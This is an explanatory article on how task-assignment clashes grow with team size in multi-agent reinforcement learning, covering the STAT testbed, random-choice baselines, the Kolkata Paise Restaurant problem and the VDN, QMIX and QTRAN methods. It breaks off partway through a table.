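# How coordination failures grow with team size in multi-agent reinforcement learning task assignment

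## Why might more agents not get more work done?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots or simulated workers, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. One of its standard problems is task assignment, where each agent on a team has to choose a job from a list. When the agents choose separately, two of them can pick the same job and waste effort, and a larger team has more ways for this to happen. How much an additional agent contributes depends on how fast the wasted effort grows with team size and on whether the learning method can limit it.

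For example, three robots might start at a depot with twelve jobs to do at different points on a map. They all choose a job at the same moment, without knowing what the others will pick. If they pick three different jobs, all three set off. If two pick the same job, one keeps it and the other waits a turn before choosing again. With five robots, the jobs should in principle get done faster, since each robot has two or three to do instead of four. But the number of pairs that could pick the same job rises from three to ten.

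It is not obvious which effect is larger. A robot that loses a clash loses one turn, while a trip across the map can take many, so a large team that clashes often may still finish before a small team that never clashes. But near the end of the list, five robots may have only two jobs left, and then three of them can add nothing, however well they have learned.

In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) simulated this situation with the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed (STAT). Two of its settings match the example, with twelve tasks on the same map and either three or five agents. With three of the learning methods they compared, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, larger teams clashed more often but still finished their tasks sooner.

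### Learning from reward

At each timestep, a reinforcement-learning agent observes the state, takes an action, and receives a reward. For a robot on the map, the state consists of the positions of all the robots and the jobs that remain open. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to events such as finishing a job or letting time pass. An episode is one complete run, here from the depot to the last job, and the return is the total reward over the episode. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and learning means changing the policy to increase the return.

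The reward of the moment is a poor guide to action, because a robot that sets off for a distant job may earn nothing for many timesteps. Many methods therefore estimate Q-values. A Q-value is the return to expect after taking a given action in a given state and acting by the learned policy from then on. Q-learning, the method behind most of the algorithms discussed below, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the correction that the agent makes after every step:

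Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this update, r is the reward received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available to the agent in that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a robot's estimate for "take job 4" is 10, it receives a reward of −1, and the best estimate in the next state is 16. If γ is 1, the new target is −1 + 16 = 15. If α is 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 10 to 15, which makes it 10.5.

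An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never discover which actions it had underrated. Agents therefore explore by picking a random action with probability ε and otherwise taking the one that looks best. Training usually starts with a high ε and lowers it. Cardei and colleagues lowered it over the first 20 or 40 per cent of training. To measure the trained teams, they switched learning off and had each policy act deterministically, so the clashes they counted in those teams did not come from random exploration.

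### One reward for the whole team

When there are several agents, the environment responds to their joint action, which is the combination of actions that all agents take at one timestep. This setting is modeled as a cooperative Markov game, which consists of n agents, a set of states S, a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to s′ under the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), one reward function R(s, a) shared by all agents, and a discount factor γ. The agents look for policies that together maximize the expected sum of γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) over the timesteps t.

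In STAT, every agent sees the whole state, including where the other agents are and which tasks are open. Much of the literature deals with the case where each agent sees only part of the state, which makes the problem far harder to solve exactly. Agents in STAT still can't see what the others are choosing at the same moment, but their clashes can't be explained by part of the state being hidden.

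When all agents share a single reward function, a robot that finishes a job and a robot that wastes its turn receive the same reward, so each has to work out what its own choice contributed. Rewarding each agent only for its own tasks would make the signal clearer. Holder, Jaques and Mesbahi (2024) considered that option for satellites that divide up regions of the Earth in *Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Satellite Assignment Problems*. They found that many agents then crowd onto the most valuable tasks, even when only one of them can do the work.

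### The number of joint assignments

The most direct way to prevent clashes is to have one central learner choose actions for all the robots. It would learn a Q-value for each joint action, which is a combination of one action per robot, and choose the joint action with the highest value. Sending two robots to one job would have a lower Q-value than spreading them out, so the learner would come to avoid it.

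Adding agents can make assignment harder because the number of possible joint assignments grows exponentially with team size. If each of n free agents can choose any of m open tasks, there are mⁿ joint assignments. With twelve tasks, three agents have 12³ = 1,728 joint assignments and five have 12⁵ = 248,832. The largest team in STAT has nine agents and 25 tasks, which gives about 3.8 trillion. The number grows quickly even when each agent has few options. *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems* (2025) gives the example of six agents with five actions each, which have 15,625 joint actions.

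A deep Q-network (DQN), the usual neural-network form of Q-learning, has one output for every action, so a central DQN for five agents and twelve tasks needs 248,832 outputs for task choices alone. It also has to learn the values of these joint assignments by trying them. Cardei and colleagues trained each method for two million timesteps on the map in the example, which is about eight trials per joint assignment if spread evenly. Those eight trials would have to cover every state the team might be in, and on many timesteps the agents are travelling and have nothing to choose. They could run the central DQN only with three agents.

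These figures are for the start of an episode, when every agent is free and the number of joint assignments is largest. As agents set off and tasks disappear from the list, both m and n fall. With two free agents and seven open tasks, for example, there are only 49 joint assignments.

Adding agents also lowers the proportion of joint assignments in which every agent has a different task. Holder and colleagues count these assignments as m!/(m−n)! for n agents and m tasks, because the first agent has m choices, the second has m−1, and so on. With twelve tasks, three agents have 1,320 such assignments, or 76 per cent of all joint assignments, while five agents have 95,040, or 38 per cent.

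A central chooser can fix one agent's action at a time, as *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems* proposes, so that the options add up across agents instead of multiplying. Five agents with twelve tasks each then require sixty options in all. But, as Amato points out, each agent's action in methods of this type depends on what the earlier agents chose, so the team needs central control or communication when it chooses.

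### The classical assignment problem

A problem can have many possible combinations and still be easy for a computer to solve. One example is the classical assignment problem from operations research, which is much like the problem of the robots at the depot. A planner has a table of values βᵢⱼ, one for each agent i and task j. Writing xᵢⱼ = 1 if agent i gets task j and 0 otherwise, the planner maximizes the sum of βᵢⱼxᵢⱼ over all agents and tasks, giving each agent exactly one task and each task at most one agent. In 1955 Harold Kuhn published a method that solves this without checking every combination, and its computing time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the table.

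The planner can keep two robots from choosing the same job. For example, robot 1 is worth 9 on job A and 8 on job B, while robot 2 is worth 9 on A and 3 on B. If each robot considers only its own values, both choose A, so the team gets 9 and one robot is idle. The planner compares the two possible matchings. Sending robot 1 to A and robot 2 to B gives 9 + 3 = 12, while the reverse gives 8 + 9 = 17, so it sends robot 1 to B and robot 2 to A.

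Learning agents lack both of the planner's advantages. First, they aren't given the table, so they have to estimate it from experience, and its entries shift because a job's value depends on where it leaves the robot for the next one. Holder and colleagues note that when assignments repeat and each one alters the state, finding the best sequence is NP-hard except in trivial cases, meaning that no polynomial-time method is known for it. Second, agents who choose separately have no planner to impose the rule of one agent per task, so they have to learn to follow it. In the small case, both robots could know their own rows perfectly and still both choose A.

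Agents can fail to coordinate even when they know the whole table. If two matchings are equally good, the agents must all act on the same one, and Amato shows that separate Q-values cannot guarantee this. Each agent sees a tie between its own actions, and two agents can break their ties in incompatible ways.

### Who learns and who chooses

Researchers have settled on three arrangements, which differ in how much the agents share during training and when choosing actions. At one extreme, a single controller learns from everything and picks every agent's action. This offers the most information but scales worst. At the other extreme, each agent learns and chooses alone, treating the others as part of the environment. This is simple and works with any single-agent method, but the environment keeps changing as the other agents learn. For independent Q-learning, the conditions under which the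 estimates converge remain an open question.

Central training with separate choice, the most common arrangement, lies between these. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information, including the other agents' actions and an estimate of the whole team's value. Afterwards, each agent acts only on what it observes itself. The boundaries are loose, and Amato writes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined this arrangement. It is attractive for task assignment because agents can learn together from their clashes without having to consult each other later.

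Cardei and colleagues compared nine methods across the three arrangements. Six work with Q-values, and the other three are actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) directly with the help of a second network (the critic) that estimates the expected return from a state.

| Method | Training | Choice | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | central | central | One network scores every joint action |
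| FDQN | central | central | Splits the joint action into factors, which avoids the full list |
| VDN | central | separate | Adds up one value per agent to get the team's Q-value |
| QMIX | central | separate | Combines the agents' values through a network that never lowers the team's value when one agent's value rises |
| QTRAN | central | separate | Learns a less restricted team value and ties the agents' values to it by constraints |
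| MAPPO | central | separate | One actor per agent and a central critic, with a limit on how far each update moves the policy |
| MAA2C | central | separate | Also separate actors and a central critic, with a simpler update |
| IQL | separate | separate | Each agent learns its own Q-values |
| IPPO | separate | separate | MAPPO's update, but each agent has its own critic |

VDN, QMIX and QTRAN are value-decomposition methods. They learn the team's Q-value as a combination of individual values, so that each agent can choose actions using its own values after training on the team's result.

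MAPPO and IPPO differ less in STAT than their labels in the table might suggest. Every agent already sees the full state, so MAPPO's central critic has little information that IPPO's separate critics lack. The two methods have identical average returns in seven of the nine settings that Cardei and colleagues report.

### When all agents use the same network

Parameter sharing, a common shortcut, makes these arrangements even harder to tell apart. All agents use one neural network, which is trained on the experience of every agent. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual form, in which the network also receives the agent's identity as a string of zeros with a single one in that agent's place. A team can then grow without a new network for every member. Strictly speaking, "independent"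 agents that share a network no longer train separately, and Amato observes that the standard versions of IPPO, including those with the most impressive results, use parameter sharing.

Sharing one network among all agents makes it harder for robots at a depot to choose different jobs. In STAT, all agents start from the same point and observe the same state. If the shared network received nothing else, it would compute the same scores for every robot, and all five would pick the same job because the trained policies are deterministic. Only the agent number can separate them on the first move, so the network has to learn to give robots 3 and 4 different answers based on that number alone. This probably applies to the STAT results, because Cardei and colleagues ran IQL, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN on code in the style of PyMARL, a research library, and Papoudakis and colleagues note that the original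 PyMARL assumes shared parameters.

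## How are wasted choices counted, and how many would chance produce?

STAT reduces task assignment to a few rules, so researchers can count clashes instead of inferring them from the team's score. Cardei and colleagues adapted it from an earlier simulation in which agents tagged the victims of a mass-casualty emergency. They kept the process of choosing a task, travelling to it and working on it, and removed everything specific to emergencies. All agents start at the same point on a rectangular map and move at the same speed. The tasks are scattered across the map, and each takes the same number of timesteps to carry out.

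### The rules of STAT

An agent is always in one of four modes. In select mode, it chooses an open task. If it gets that task, it switches to move mode and travels there in a straight line. On arrival, it switches to execute mode and works for a fixed number of timesteps to complete the task. It then returns to select mode if any task is still open, and otherwise enters idle mode. The episode ends when the team has completed every task or reached the maximum number of timesteps.

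Once an agent has a task, it can't switch to a better one on the way or hand the task to a teammate who becomes free closer to it. This makes choices rare. A team with twelve tasks makes only twelve successful choices in a completed episode, however long the episode lasts, and each choice occupies an agent until it has travelled to the task and finished it.

The simulator enforces commitment through action masking, which removes invalid actions before an agent chooses. Before masking, an agent has m + 3 actions at every timestep: selecting each of the m tasks, moving, executing and idling. In move mode it can only move, and in execute mode it can only execute. In select mode it can pick any open task that a teammate doesn't already have. Without masks, agents would spend much of their training learning that they can't work on a task before they reach it.

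Masking also forces a free agent to choose a task whenever any are open. If three agents become free at the same timestep and only two tasks remain, at least two agents must choose the same task, even under a perfect central controller. STAT's counts include these unavoidable clashes along with the avoidable ones.

All agents observe the same state, which consists of the distances between agents and tasks, each agent's mode, and whether each task is open, taken or complete. Agents can pass through one another and don't have to find routes, so a larger team never loses time to congestion.

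If several agents select the same task at the same timestep, the nearest one gets it and the task leaves the list. The others idle for that timestep and choose again at the next if any tasks are left. If two agents are equally near, the simulator assigns the task by agent number. This tie-break settles every clash at the first timestep, because all the agents are at the same point. Later in the episode, giving the task to the nearest agent partly reduces the loss from a clash, because that agent has the shortest trip.

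### Counting clashes at one decision opportunity

A decision opportunity is a timestep at which at least one free agent chooses among open tasks. Let cₜ(j) be the number of agents that choose task j at timestep t. Three counts follow from these numbers:

- Assignment conflicts, Kₜ: the number of tasks with cₜ(j) > 1.
- Forced idling, Fₜ: the sum of cₜ(j) − 1 over all tasks that at least one agent chose.
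- Distinct assignments, Dₜ: the number of tasks with cₜ(j) ≥ 1.

Conflicts are counted by task and forced idling by agent, so a team can have fewer conflicts and still do worse. Suppose five robots are at the depot. If two choose job A, two choose job B, and one chooses job C, there are two conflicts, two robots idle, and three jobs start. If all five choose job A, there is only one conflict, but four robots idle and only one job starts.

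Five free agents can split across tasks in seven patterns. With twelve tasks, there are 248,832 joint assignments, and the last column gives the share that has each pattern.

| Agents on each chosen task | Conflicts | Forced idling | Distinct assignments | Share of joint assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 38.2% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 47.7% |
| 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8.0% |
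| 3, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5.3% |
| 3, 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 4, 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.005% |

In every row, forced idling and distinct assignments add up to five. This holds for any team, because each chosen task keeps exactly one agent and sends the rest away. If nₜ is the number of free agents at timestep t, then

Dₜ = nₜ − Fₜ

At a given opportunity, then, distinct assignments and forced idling give the same information. The number of conflicts also helps show how agents are clashing. If forced idling is much higher than the number of conflicts, many agents are choosing the same few tasks. If the two are equal, every clash is between two agents.

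A pile-up can also last longer than one timestep. Suppose five agents with the same policy all choose job A at the start. One leaves, and the other four stay at the depot, observing the same state. If nothing in their policy distinguishes them, they all choose the same job again, and only one more leaves. The team loses 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 turns before the last agent leaves, but the conflict count is four. With n agents and at least as many tasks, the team loses n(n − 1)/2 turns from n − 1 conflicts, so nine agents lose 36 turns from eight conflicts.

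### Averages over a whole episode

Most of the figures that Cardei and colleagues report are averages over an episode. Let H be the number of timesteps in the episode and M the number of tasks that the team completes. Their main averages are:

- Conflict rate: the sum of Kₜ over the episode, divided by H.
- Throughput: M / H.
- Assignment diversity: the sum of Dₜ over the episode, divided by H. Dividing this again by the number of agents n gives per-agent diversity.

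They trained every method five times with different random seeds, ran 20 test episodes at each evaluation, and reported the mean across the five runs with a 95 per cent confidence interval.

Dividing by H makes conflict rates hard to compare between maps. A team with six conflicts in 50 timesteps has a conflict rate of 0.12. If every trip took twice as long and the episode lasted 100 timesteps, the same six conflicts would give a rate of 0.06, even though the agents chose no better. The same problem can arise when comparing methods on one map, because a slower team's conflicts are divided by more timesteps.

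Two other measures avoid this problem. Conflicts per task, the episode's total conflicts divided by m, doesn't depend on episode length. Cardei and colleagues also divide conflicts by the average number of free agents times the episode length. That product is the number of individual choices in the episode, so a timestep with three free agents counts three times as much as a timestep with one.

In a completed episode, each of the m tasks needs one successful choice, and every other choice ends in a forced idle turn, so the total number of choices is m plus the number of forced idle turns. A team that finishes twelve tasks and loses three turns to forced idling has made fifteen choices and wasted a fifth of them.

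The same reasoning shows that assignment diversity adds little to throughput. A task leaves the list as soon as an agent gets it, so the team takes on each task exactly once. Over a completed episode, the sum of Dₜ is m, which is also the number of completed tasks M. Average assignment diversity therefore equals throughput, and

per-agent diversity = throughput / n

The published figures for COMA, another actor-critic method that Cardei and colleagues tried as an exploratory addition, fit this. With nine agents, COMA has a throughput of 0.251. Dividing that by nine gives 0.028, the per-agent diversity they report. The two numbers are within 0.002 in all nine settings. Small gaps can arise when a team runs out of time, because a task an agent has taken but not finished counts towards diversity but not throughput.

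The per-agent diversity values that Cardei and colleagues list for VDN and the other main methods don't fit the formula. VDN's value with nine agents is 0.668. By the definition above, the team would take on about six new tasks at every timestep and run through all 25 in about four timesteps, but VDN's throughput of 0.268 rules this out. These values must be on a different scale from the COMA figures.

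Per-agent diversity is by definition determined by throughput and team size, so it is not independent evidence of how well agents divide the work. A fall means only that throughput has grown by a smaller factor than the team, although Cardei and colleagues take the fall in larger teams as a sign that added agents don't broaden the division of labor in proportion to their number. Going from three agents to five, throughput would have to rise by 67 per cent to keep per-agent diversity level. It can fall short of that without any clashes, for example because four agents have nothing left to do while the fifth makes a long trip to the last task. Forced idling and conflicts are better evidence on clashes, since the team can finish the same tasks with many of them or none.

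### What random choice would produce

A count of clashes means little without an estimate of how many to expect from agents that don't coordinate. In the simplest baseline, each of n free agents independently picks one of m open tasks with equal probability.

The expected number of distinct assignments takes three steps to work out. One agent passes over a given task with probability 1 − 1/m. All n agents pass over it with probability (1 − 1/m)ⁿ, because they choose independently. At least one agent therefore chooses it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ, and adding this up over m tasks gives

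E[D] = m [1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ]

If n agents each choose a task uniformly at random, the expected number forced to idle is n − E[D], where D is the number of distinct tasks chosen. With five agents and twelve tasks, the probability that no agent chooses a given task is (11/12)⁵, or about 0.647. E[D] is therefore 12 × (1 − (11/12)⁵) ≈ 4.23, and the expected number of idle agents is about 0.77.

Random choice also makes every joint assignment equally likely, so each pattern's share in the table of seven patterns is its probability. When five agents choose at random, the most likely outcome is that two pick the same job and the other three each pick a different one. All five pick the same job about once in 20,000 tries.

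The next table covers the team sizes in STAT's two comparisons of smaller and larger teams. Its last column gives the worst case, in which all agents choose the same task and n − 1 of them idle.

| First decision | Expected distinct assignments | Expected conflicts | Expected forced idling | Chance of no clash | Forced idling if all choose alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 12 tasks | 2.76 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 76% | 2 |
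| 5 agents, 12 tasks | 4.23 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 38% | 4 |
| 5 agents, 25 tasks | 4.62 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 65% | 4 |
| 9 agents, 25 tasks | 7.69 | 1.19 | 1.31 | 19% | 8 |

Expected forced idling roughly triples in both comparisons, although the teams less than double in size, because clashes depend on the number of pairs of agents. Any two agents pick the same task with probability 1/m, and n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so when tasks are plentiful forced idling is close to n(n − 1)/(2m). With twelve tasks, this approximation gives 0.25 for three agents and 0.83 for five. It is slightly too high because three agents on one task form three pairs but lose only two turns.

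In both comparisons, an individual agent's risk of losing its turn rises from about 8 to about 15 per cent. The comparisons are therefore closely matched at the first decision, even though one has twelve tasks and the other has 25.

Even when agents choose at random, adding more of them raises the expected number of distinct tasks chosen. An agent that joins n others picks a task that nobody else has chosen with probability (1 − 1/m)ⁿ, where m is the number of tasks. With twelve tasks, the fourth agent adds 0.77 of a distinct assignment on average and the fifth adds 0.71. With 25 tasks, going from five agents to nine adds an average of 3.07 distinct assignments. Each new agent adds less than the one before, but the contribution never becomes negative. If a larger team earns a lower return in STAT, the cause therefore can't be that random clashes make it take on fewer tasks at the start.

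Learned policies can produce more clashes than uniform random choice if all agents prefer the same tasks. Two agents choosing between two tasks clash half the time if each picks with equal odds. If both prefer the same task and independently pick it 80 per cent of the time, they clash with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Agents at the same depot can easily share a preference, because the nearest job is the same for all of them. Always going to the nearest open job is sensible for a lone robot, but five robots following that rule from the depot would all choose the same job on the first move, which is the worst case.

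Random choosers also recover from clashes faster than identical ones, because the losers choose again independently and will probably pick different tasks. If no teammate returns in the meantime, five random choosers with twelve tasks lose about 0.78 turns on average before all have left the depot, and about 0.77 of that is lost at the first timestep. Five identical agents can lose ten turns.

### Why the baseline fits only the first decision

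All the figures in the table, like the counts of joint assignments, are for the start of an episode, when every agent is free and every task is open. The expected number of clashes at a later decision can be lower or higher than at the first. A lone free agent can't clash with anyone, while two free agents choosing at random clash one time in seven if seven tasks are open and half the time if only two are.

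These numbers also shouldn't be compared with averages over an episode. For nine agents and 25 tasks, random choice gives 1.19 conflicts at the first decision, while Cardei and colleagues report a conflict rate of about 0.07 for VDN in that setting. This doesn't show that VDN removed nearly all the conflicts chance would produce, because its rate is per timestep, and agents spend most timesteps travelling or working. At a throughput of 0.268, the 25 tasks take about 93 timesteps, so the rate amounts to between six and seven conflicts over the whole episode.

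That total doesn't show that VDN is worse than chance either, because it includes every later decision, while the 1.19 covers only the first. Comparing a trained team with chance over a whole episode would require running random choosers on the same maps and counting their conflicts to the end. Cardei and colleagues compared nine methods, none of which is a random chooser. The first-decision figures still show how quickly conflicts should increase with team size if learning does nothing to prevent them.

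### The Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem

Late in an episode, there may be about as many free agents as open tasks. Physicists and economists have studied this case using the example of laborers in Kolkata, who used to walk to lunch at cheap restaurants named after the paise, the smallest Indian coin. Anyone who found his restaurant full went hungry, because walking to another would have made him late for work. *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (Chakrabarti, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2007) turned this into a game with N customers and N restaurants. Every day all customers choose at the same time, and each restaurant serves one person, picked at random if several turn up. The others miss lunch.

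A restaurant corresponds to a task in STAT and a missed lunch to a forced idle turn. STAT gives a contested task to the nearest agent instead of a random one, but this doesn't change how many agents lose out. The measure of success is utilization, the fraction of restaurants that serve somebody. When there are as many customers as restaurants, this is also the fraction of customers who eat.

Setting n = m = N in the formula for distinct assignments and dividing by N gives the utilization under random choice:

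1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ

As N grows, (1 − 1/N)ᴺ approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. Utilization therefore approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. In a large city, random choice leaves about 37 per cent of customers hungry and the same share of restaurants empty. Utilization is slightly higher in small groups, at 0.67 for five customers and five restaurants.

Chakrabarti and colleagues also allow for unequal numbers of customers and restaurants. With λ customers per restaurant, the fraction of restaurants in use approaches 1 − e^(−λ). For five agents and twelve tasks, λ = 5/12, which gives 4.09 distinct assignments, close to the exact 4.23. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013), a review of such games, treats uniform random choice as the natural benchmark of efficiency.

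The baseline assumes that one customer at each crowded restaurant still gets lunch. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes a harsher version in which everyone who shares a restaurant goes hungry. Utilization under random choice then falls from 1 − 1/e to 1/e, or about 0.37. Under this rule, adding agents could reduce the number of tasks under way, because the expected number of agents that get a task, n(1 − 1/m)ⁿ⁻¹, peaks when there are about as many agents as tasks. STAT's rule is milder because one agent always keeps the contested task.

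### What learning rules achieve in the restaurants

A planner could send each customer to a different restaurant and reach full utilization on the first day. Customers who choose separately have to learn from experience where to go, and several plausible rules leave them worse off than choosing at random. All customers in these studies rank the restaurants the same way, because some serve tastier food.

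Chakrabarti and colleagues simulated 1,000 customers for a million days. Under one rule, a customer who gets lunch goes to the top-ranked restaurant the next day, and a customer who fails there picks at random among the others. Utilization settles at 0.43, because everyone who ate one day goes to the same restaurant the next, and only one of them can eat there. Under another rule, a customer who gets lunch returns to the same restaurant once before trying the top-ranked one, while a customer who misses lunch tries a restaurant that was empty. This raises utilization to 0.77.

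Ghosh, Chatterjee and colleagues (2010), in *Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem*, compared further rules:

| Rule for the next day | Utilization |
|---|---|
| Choose at random among restaurants that were empty the day before | 0.46 |
| Choose at random, with better-ranked restaurants more likely in proportion to rank | 0.58 |
| Choose uniformly at random | 0.63 |
| Return with probability 1/(the previous day's crowd), otherwise go elsewhere at random | 0.80 |

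Avoiding the previous day's crowds fails to spread customers out when everybody does it. If 46 per cent of restaurants had customers yesterday, all the customers go to the other 54 per cent today and leave the first group empty.

The rule that reaches 0.80 works because, on average, one person from each crowd stays. A customer who was alone always returns, and two customers who chose the same restaurant each return with probability one half. Ghosh and colleagues estimate the result by assuming that no restaurant ever gets more than two people. The fraction of restaurants with two customers must then equal the fraction with none; call it a. On any day, both customers leave a quarter of the crowded restaurants, and some of the customers who move fill empty restaurants. These flows balance when a = (1 − a)/4, so a = 0.2. A fifth of the restaurants are empty, a fifth have two customers and three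 fifths have one, which gives a utilization of 0.80.

Customers can reach full utilization if they have a reason to stay where they succeed. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that if all restaurants are equally good, it is enough for customers who eat to return to the same restaurant and for the others to move to one that was empty. Each day at least one more person finds a restaurant of their own, so everyone is eating within about N days. If restaurants are ranked, customers have an incentive to leave a poor one, and the arrangement breaks down. Ghosh and colleagues give a fixed rule that avoids this by rotation. Anyone who eats moves up one rank the next day, or from the top restaurant to the bottom, and anyone who misses lunch tries the same restaurant again. This also reaches full utilization within N days, but customers must accept moving from the best restaurant to the worst.

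Chakrabarti (2023), in *Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence*, reports that a modified crowd-avoiding rule fills every restaurant in about eN days, which would be around 24 days for nine customers. Rules that use only the previous day's outcome seem to level off at a utilization of about 0.80, but they reach that level in around ten days whatever the size of the city.

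These rules don't carry over directly to STAT. A restaurant is open again the next day, but a task disappears once an agent has taken it, so no agent can repeat a successful choice within an episode. The closest equivalent to a daily lunch is the first decision of each training episode, which the same agents face repeatedly from the same depot. The agents also have two advantages over the laborers. They share one reward, so none gains by leaving a poor task for a better one at the team's expense, and their agent numbers can distinguish them from the first timestep.

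## How do VDN, QMIX and QTRAN divide the team's value among agents?

Because the agents in STAT share one reward, each has to work out what its own choice contributed, which is called the credit-assignment problem. VDN (value-decomposition networks), QMIX and QTRAN all address it by learning individual values that together account for the team's Q-value, but they differ in how those values are allowed to combine.

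*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes how agents that learn independently from a shared reward can mistake rewards earned by teammates for the result of their own actions. Suppose robot 1 always takes a job that adds 5 to the team's return, while robot 2 is still exploring and adds 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. Robot 1 sees the same action lead to a return of 15 on some occasions and 5 on others, though the difference comes entirely from robot 2. Each additional teammate adds more of this noise.

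A central learner doesn't have this problem, but it can end up with what Sunehag and colleagues call a lazy agent. In their example, a two-player soccer team is rewarded for goals. Once one player becomes the better scorer, the team does worse whenever the other one shoots, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice it needs.

### The Individual-Global-Max condition

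After training, each agent picks the action with its highest individual value, without consulting the others. These separate choices need to form the joint action that is best for the team. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this requirement Individual-Global-Max (IGM). Let Q(s, a) be the team's Q-value for the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) in state s, and let Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) be agent i's individual value for its own action. IGM holds in state s if

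argmax Q(s, a) = ( argmax Q₁(s, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(s, aₙ) )

where argmax stands for the action with the highest value. If agents see only part of the state, each agent's individual values depend on its own past observations and actions instead of s.

IGM restricts only which action each agent values most. Suppose the team does best when robot 1 takes job B and robot 2 takes job A. Robot 1 could value B at 1, robot 2 could value A at 1, and both could value everything else at 0. These values satisfy IGM, although they contain no information about how good the other choices are. Such values always exist when all agents see the whole state and one joint action is best. Learning them from experience is hard because the agents don't know in advance which joint action that is.

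IGM also reduces the computation needed for training. The target in Q-learning includes the highest Q-value in the next state, which a central learner has to find among all joint actions. If IGM holds, the algorithm can maximize each agent's values separately. With five agents each choosing among twelve tasks, it compares 60 values instead of 248,832.

### VDN adds up the individual values

VDN represents the team's Q-value as a sum:

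Q_team(s, a) = Q₁(s, a₁) + Q₂(s, a₂) + … + Qₙ(s, aₙ)

A sum satisfies IGM because each agent's action affects only one term, so agent i maximizes the total by maximizing Qᵢ, whatever the other agents do.

The algorithm trains all the individual values together by comparing their sum with the usual Q-learning target y, here with the maximum taken over joint actions:

y = r + γ max Q_team(s′, a′)

loss = ( y − Q_team(s, a) )²

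This is called a temporal-difference loss because it measures the gap between predictions made one timestep apart. To keep the target steady, the algorithm computes y with an older copy of the networks, which it updates only periodically.

The gradient of the loss with respect to each agent's value is −2(y − Q_team), which is the same for every agent, regardless of how much each contributed to the error. If two robots' values are 4 and 6 and the target is 14, their sum is 4 too low, and the gradient is −8 for both. With a learning rate of 0.1, both values rise by 0.8, to 4.8 and 6.8.

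The credit gets sorted out over many timesteps, because each correction applies only to the actions that the agents took. For two agents, the loss can also be written as

( (y − Q₂) − Q₁ )²

Agent 1 therefore learns to predict the target minus agent 2's value. In the example with returns of 15 and 5, robot 2's values for its two actions come to differ by 10. Subtracting robot 2's value for the action it took from each return leaves robot 1 the same number to predict both times, so robot 2's exploration no longer adds noise to robot 1's learning.

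An agent's individual value in VDN is not a forecast of what that agent will earn, because adding 3 to all of robot 1's values and subtracting 3 from all of robot 2's changes neither the sum nor either robot's choices. The split can still be easy to interpret. Sunehag and colleagues plotted it for Fetch, a game in which two agents carry objects back to a drop point and share the reward. Each agent's value generally rose just before that agent scored, even though the reward did not depend on which one scored.

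The main weakness of a sum is that each agent's contribution can't depend on what the others are doing. If robot 1 switches from job A to job B, the sum changes by the same amount whatever robot 2 has chosen. If the true Q-value doesn't behave this way, VDN can only approximate it. IGM still holds between the individual values and the learned sum, but the joint action with the highest sum may not be the best one for the team.

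### QMIX lets the effect of a choice vary

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaced the sum with a small neural network called the mixing network. It takes the individual values as inputs and outputs the team's Q-value. The network may combine them in any way that meets the monotonicity condition:

∂Q_team / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

In words, raising one agent's individual value never lowers the team's value. This is enough for IGM because, from any joint action, the agents can switch one at a time to the actions with their highest individual values without lowering the team's value. The joint action they end with is therefore at least as good for the team as any other.

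QMIX enforces the condition through the mixing network's weights, which it never lets fall below zero. With one hidden layer, the calculation is

Q_team = w₂ · g( W₁q + b₁ ) + b₂

Here q is the list of individual values, W₁ and w₂ are weights, b₁ and b₂ are biases, and g is a function that never decreases. The biases can be negative, because adding a constant doesn't affect whether the output rises with q.

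Separate networks, called hypernetworks, recalculate the mixing network's weights and biases from the state at each timestep. Each hypernetwork that produces weights is a single linear layer followed by an absolute value, which keeps the weights non-negative. Hypernetworks let the state affect the team's value in any way. If the state were fed into the mixing network along with the individual values, the non-negative weights would force the team's value to move in only one direction as each feature of the state increased.

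QMIX uses the same squared loss as VDN, but its corrections differ between agents. By the chain rule, the gradient for agent i is

−2(y − Q_team) · ∂Q_team/∂Qᵢ

An agent whose choice has little effect on the team's value in the current state therefore receives a small correction.

Rashid and colleagues built a two-step game to show what this makes possible. In the first step, agent 1 chooses between two follow-up games. One gives a reward of 7 whatever the agents do. In the other, the reward depends on both agents' actions. The table shows the rewards for this second game and the values each method learned.

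| Joint action | Payoff | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
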